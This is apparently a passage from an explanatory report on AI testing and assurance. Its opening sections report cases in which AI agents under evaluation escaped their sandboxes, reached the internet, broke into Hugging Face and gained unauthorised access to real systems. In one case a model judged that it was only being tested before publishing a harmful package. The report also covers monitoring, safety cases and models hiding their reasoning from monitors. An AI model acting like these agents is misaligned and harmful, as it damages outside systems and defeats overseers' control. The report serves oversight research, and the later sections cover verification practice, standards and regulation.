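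OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. In June, staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity then overloaded the package service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the faults it had identified and restarted the evaluations three days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already monitored the reasoning of many models in training, but this monitoring did not cover the evaluations that led to the break-in.

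On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It found them by reviewing old evaluations. Anthropic says a third-party test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake, although the model was told there was no connection. The models therefore had some evidence that the systems around them were real and some that those systems were part of an exercise.

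A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in the letter, one model, Mythos 5, recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Believing that it is being tested can therefore make an agent more reckless as well as better behaved.

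Before these incidents, Anthropic generally had automated tools review only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. This saves money but easily misses rare events. If three runs went badly wrong and a team reviews a random 5 percent of all its runs, it has only about a 14 percent chance of seeing any of the three.

### The cost of isolation

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model's API. The testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each task has a solution, and state any limits on the model as instructions. For example, "You should not access the internet" is safer than "You do not have internet access", which may be false. During the run, a monitor should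 follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stop the test if the agent goes beyond those limits.

Monitoring a model during testing takes much more work than starting an accuracy test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. People must also respond to alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

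The delays were probably a larger burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of the most serious class of cyberattack. The table lists work that the two companies stopped. Much of it was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score.

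| Company | Work stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its production RL environments | About a month from April, before it found the incidents |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations of pre-release models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Internal cyber evaluations of pre-release models | "Briefly" |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
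| OpenAI | ExploitGym | From 20 July |
| OpenAI | Training and use of the research model and its derivatives | From 25 July |
| Help Net Security on OpenAI | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 26 August |

OpenAI stopped work again in September, pausing training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company resumed training with stronger defences. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. The company said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας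 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Anthropic used its April freeze to check its training environments and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to opportunities for cheating. In a wider security effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Few companies that test a chat assistant could spare that many people, but a company needs far less isolation if its model can't run code or reach other systems.

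There is some evidence that the new monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour, so the replay may be like testing a model on its own training data. Better evidence comes from a separate incident in September, when an agent in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

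### Safety cases before training

Companies usually evaluate a model after training and before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and OpenAI traced some of their behaviour to training, so a check before release would have come too late. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models.

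Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to the training run itself. For example, a developer might claim that agents can't reach the internet during training. To support the claim, it could describe the network controls, report that a search for escape routes found none, and show that the same search does find routes that engineers have planted. Without the last step, a reader can't judge how likely the search was to find a real escape route.

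OpenAI's guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning, recommend reviewing the training tasks, penalising attempts to exploit the test environment, and keeping transcripts where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stopping training if that rate reaches a set level. They advise against showing the chain of thought to automated graders, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its real reasoning from the monitors.

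OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, but it had begun to use them by 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that safety cases and stricter evidence requirements slow the company's releases, and that it now thinks frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continuously attack this isolation to look for gaps. A model needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's advisory group may take part in these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

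On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry adopt capability thresholds and that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build a system that passes the next threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations to decide when a model reaches a threshold. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published perplexity values on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

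## What practitioners report and certifiers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic can assign large teams to testing, but surveys of other organisations describe much smaller efforts. Most of these surveys cover security or ordinary software, so there is no good estimate of how many teams fuzz their models or run a verifier on them.

### How companies handle attacks on their models

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a model developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Yet only three of the 25 that gave a clear answer said they secured their machine-learning systems, and the other 22 said they lacked the right tools. Five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready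 to assign staff to the problem.

The interviewers also asked which attack would do the most harm. Ten answers were poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and six were model theft. Only two were adversarial examples, the altered inputs that fuzzers and gradient attacks look for. None were adversarial examples in the physical world, such as an altered road sign. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because the organisations had no physical products such as cars or drones. Many security analysts also assumed that libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already protected models against attack.

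These interviews predate the wide use of large language models and left out start-ups, and most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe. Later studies still describe low awareness. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 72 practitioners who knew little about security threats because their employers put working features first. In another study, with 21 participants, a main difficulty was lack of exposure to the attacks and the tools for testing them. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), however, cites evidence from 15 interviews with practitioners of rudimentary attacks on systems in use.

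Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals recruited in 2023. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, but the researchers found no such link for a background in machine learning. This is weak evidence. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two questions about security background and 0.101 and 0.056 for the two about machine learning, so 0.035 counts as significant and 0.056 does not, though both are close to the usual limit of 0.05. Neither security result would be significant after a standard correction for the six such tests the researchers ran.

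### Keeping the tools working

A team that wants to test its model may find that nobody maintains the tool it needs. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 open-source tools on GitHub. They counted a tool as active if its main version had changed in the previous 180 days. On 21 January 2026, five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had closed it to changes.

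The researchers estimate that half of such tools become inactive within about 3.4 years and only 30 percent are still active after five. If a team adopted three new tools, and whether each stayed active were independent of the others, the chance that all three would still be active after five years would be about 3 percent. CleverHans, a well-known library for adversarial testing, was among the inactive tools despite having more than 6,400 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks).

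A tool that is no longer maintained may still run correctly, but PyTorch and TensorFlow keep changing, and a new version may break it. Attack methods also improve, so a model can pass an old tool's tests and fail against a newer attack. Developers then have to update the tool themselves or switch to another, whose results may not be comparable with earlier ones.

### What verification engineers report

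The most detailed evidence on proofs comes from ordinary software. In deductive verification, an engineer writes a formal description of what a program should do and uses a tool to help prove that the code always does it. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who do this work and analysed 29 of the interviews. The table shows how many raised each point.

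| Point raised | Interviewees (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Verification is most useful for critical software | 22 |
| It requires a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Slow tools are a concern | 16 |
| It is hard to discuss with non-experts | 15 |
| The tools are immature | 13 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain as the code changes | 12 |
| It is feasible only with well-defined requirements | 11 |

Seventeen of the 30 interviewees help develop the verification tools they use, and 21 worked in universities or the public sector, although most interviews covered industrial projects. People who tried verification and gave up are probably missing from the sample, so the obstacles may be more serious than these counts suggest.

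Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira (2025), in *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*, also found steep learning curves and usability problems. They collected 1,420 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and surveyed 31 practitioners. A program sorted the questions into topics, but the researchers read only 145 of them, some irrelevant, before naming the final topics.

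Some of these obstacles probably carry over to neural networks. The need for well-defined requirements is likely to be a bigger problem for image classifiers, which rarely have a full specification. Verifiers for networks can also be slow. One of Brugger's interviewees could not bear to wait more than 30 seconds for useful feedback, while a hard proof about an image classifier can take 20 minutes. That wait will bother an engineer who is trying to correct a faulty requirement, though it may not bother a team that runs its proofs overnight.

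Verifying a neural network takes partly different expertise from verifying ordinary code. Engineers who verify ordinary code often have to work out the proof's structure and annotate the code to guide the tool. α,β-CROWN and similar verifiers search for the proof automatically, so their users mainly need to know how to write the requirement, convert the network and choose the settings.

Proof maintenance also differs for neural networks. One interviewee said that verification suits stable software that does not need complete modification every day. A model that a team retrains every night does not fit that description. But when ordinary code changes, an engineer may have to repair the proof by hand, whereas a team can rerun a network verifier after retraining. The team in the running example therefore mostly needs computing time to re-verify its model. Nobody appears to have interviewed teams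 that regularly re-verify retrained models, so it isn't clear how much engineering work remains.

Brugger and colleagues also found ways to reduce the effort verification takes. Thirteen interviewees combined verification with other methods, such as testing, or recommended doing so. Ten wanted tools to produce a counterexample when a proof fails, because it helps them find the mistake. Verifiers for neural networks often do this already.

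### Testing whole vehicles

Practitioners in carmaking have described problems with testing the whole vehicle. For *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 experts, ten from industry and three from research institutes, about cars that drive themselves under set conditions without relying on a human driver. The paper lists 31 challenges but does not give the number of experts who raised each one.

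Several of these challenges resemble those of testing a single network. The experts had no reliable rule for deciding when they had tested enough, and they considered existing test automation insufficient. They also struggled to choose which traffic situations to test and to judge when a simulation was realistic enough to trust. Some said real-world tests were still necessary because simulators did not reproduce reality well enough.

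Other problems arise only when the car can act. A tester may want to measure how hard the car brakes when a pedestrian steps out two metres ahead. If the car detects the pedestrian early and slows down, that situation never occurs. Testing the perception network on a fixed set of images avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the car would stop in time.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from Bosch, helps explain why one set of images is not enough for a perception network. It defines risk as how often a situation occurs multiplied by how much harm it can do. Ordinary training gives every image the same weight, so it ignores the harm. A network can also make the same mistake for different reasons, each needing a different remedy. It might miss a stop sign because someone has stuck an adversarial pattern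 on it, or because the training data contained no signs of that design.

Heinzemann, also at Bosch, concluded that each test set should have its own purpose. The team in the running example could keep one set of everyday scenes, another of rare but dangerous ones and a third of altered images. It would need to report the results for each set separately. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of 9,000 everyday images right but only 60 percent of 1,000 dangerous ones. Its overall accuracy is 91.5 percent, so it would pass a 90 percent release gate despite failing on 400 dangerous images.

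Test sets also go out of date. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many older datasets. A network trained on such data would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians, although they move much faster.

### Proofs about aircraft components

Aircraft companies have applied verifiers to networks built for their own products. In 2021, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues at Imperial College London and Boeing used the verifier Venus on two neural-network systems that Boeing had developed. Venus identified conditions under which the systems could operate safely, or produced counterexamples when it could not show that they were safe. The group concluded that formal verification was applicable to these systems.

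*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes the verification of a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last. The researchers wrote the network's requirements as mathematical properties, including stability and monotonicity. Roughly, stability means that a small change in the readings should not make the estimate jump, and monotonicity means that the estimated life should not rise as signs of wear increase.

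These requirements should hold for every possible reading, but proving that directly would be very difficult. The researchers instead proved local versions around the points in their test dataset, so the proofs do not cover readings far from the test data. They first calculated limits on the network's outputs, much as bound propagation does, and used simulation to look for counterexamples. They did not study in detail how well the local proofs represent the original requirements, and left that to future work.

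As with ACAS Xu, the network's inputs have physical meanings, so the case is a poor guide to networks that take camera images as input. But it shows that a company can turn some of its engineering requirements into properties that existing verifiers can check.

The work was also part of an effort to influence certification. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, worked with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, on ForMuLA, a project about using formal methods to support the approval of machine-learning systems. One of the goals listed in the company's slides about the project was to propose formal methods as a way to meet key certification objectives (Collins Aerospace, 2023). EASA later said the project had identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet such objectives. Neither description is independent, because the company and the agency ran the project together.

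### What aviation and vehicle standards ask for

Aviation has had an official way to use proofs about ordinary software since 2011, when the standards body RTCA published a supplement on formal methods. There is no finished equivalent for neural networks. EASA's main guidance is the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which EASA says covers explainability, ethics and "learning assurance", the evidence that developers built and trained a model properly.

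The concept paper sets objectives but does not prescribe the tools or methods for meeting them. A developer could offer a proof or adversarial test results as evidence, but the paper requires neither. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* notes that several areas still need research into efficient and practical ways to comply. The MLEAP project chose three test cases: transcribing air-traffic radio, collision avoidance for drones (ACAS Xu), and inspecting aircraft from images.

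EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency published the first proposal in November 2025, covering AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the public had three months to comment on the first proposal. Because it is a consultation draft, it doesn't yet require anyone to formally verify a model or test it adversarially.

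The industry is also writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In the 2026 keynote *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov described it as still in development.

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) bear more directly on testing. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, so a company that follows it will use proofs. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Both are voluntary, and neither by itself creates a legal duty to carry out proofs or adversarial tests, although a customer could require them in a contract.

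ISO 21448, an older standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise an unusual sign. According to Abrecht and colleagues, carmakers who follow it must show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable and monitor vehicles in use for new risks. Fuzzing could contribute evidence about the remaining risk, but it can't replace monitoring.

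### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err. It does not require developers to prove that their models are robust or to search for such inputs, but without some adversarial testing they would struggle to show that their measures work.

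These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company that breaches its obligations could be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

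Article 15 will not apply directly to aircraft or cars, because the Act leaves their requirements to existing safety laws. Regulators have to bring its aims into those laws, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

The Act requires adversarial testing only for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires the companies that provide these models to carry out and document the tests. This covers large language models like those from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the image classifier in the running example.

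### Turning test results into evidence

Most of these rules name a goal instead of a method, so a developer has to explain why its tests are sufficient, and an auditor judges whether the evidence supports that claim. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew up 43 general requirements for such audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2 percent of the ratings. Their feedback also led the researchers to add a requirement about outside components and suppliers.

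A claim that a model is "robust" is too vague to audit unless it specifies the system, the change in conditions and the result that counts as a pass. The team in the running example might claim that its classifier correctly labels at least 85 percent of the 10,000 test images after the team adds a stated amount of random noise to them. An auditor could check that claim, but the result would not show how the model handles fog or a deliberate attack.

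An auditor who can see only the model's outputs faces the same limits as other outside testers. The auditor may also need documents, such as a record of the training data, and new evidence after each retraining.

The high ratings show that practitioners consider these requirements relevant, not that their companies meet them. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tested how well the requirements work in a real audit.
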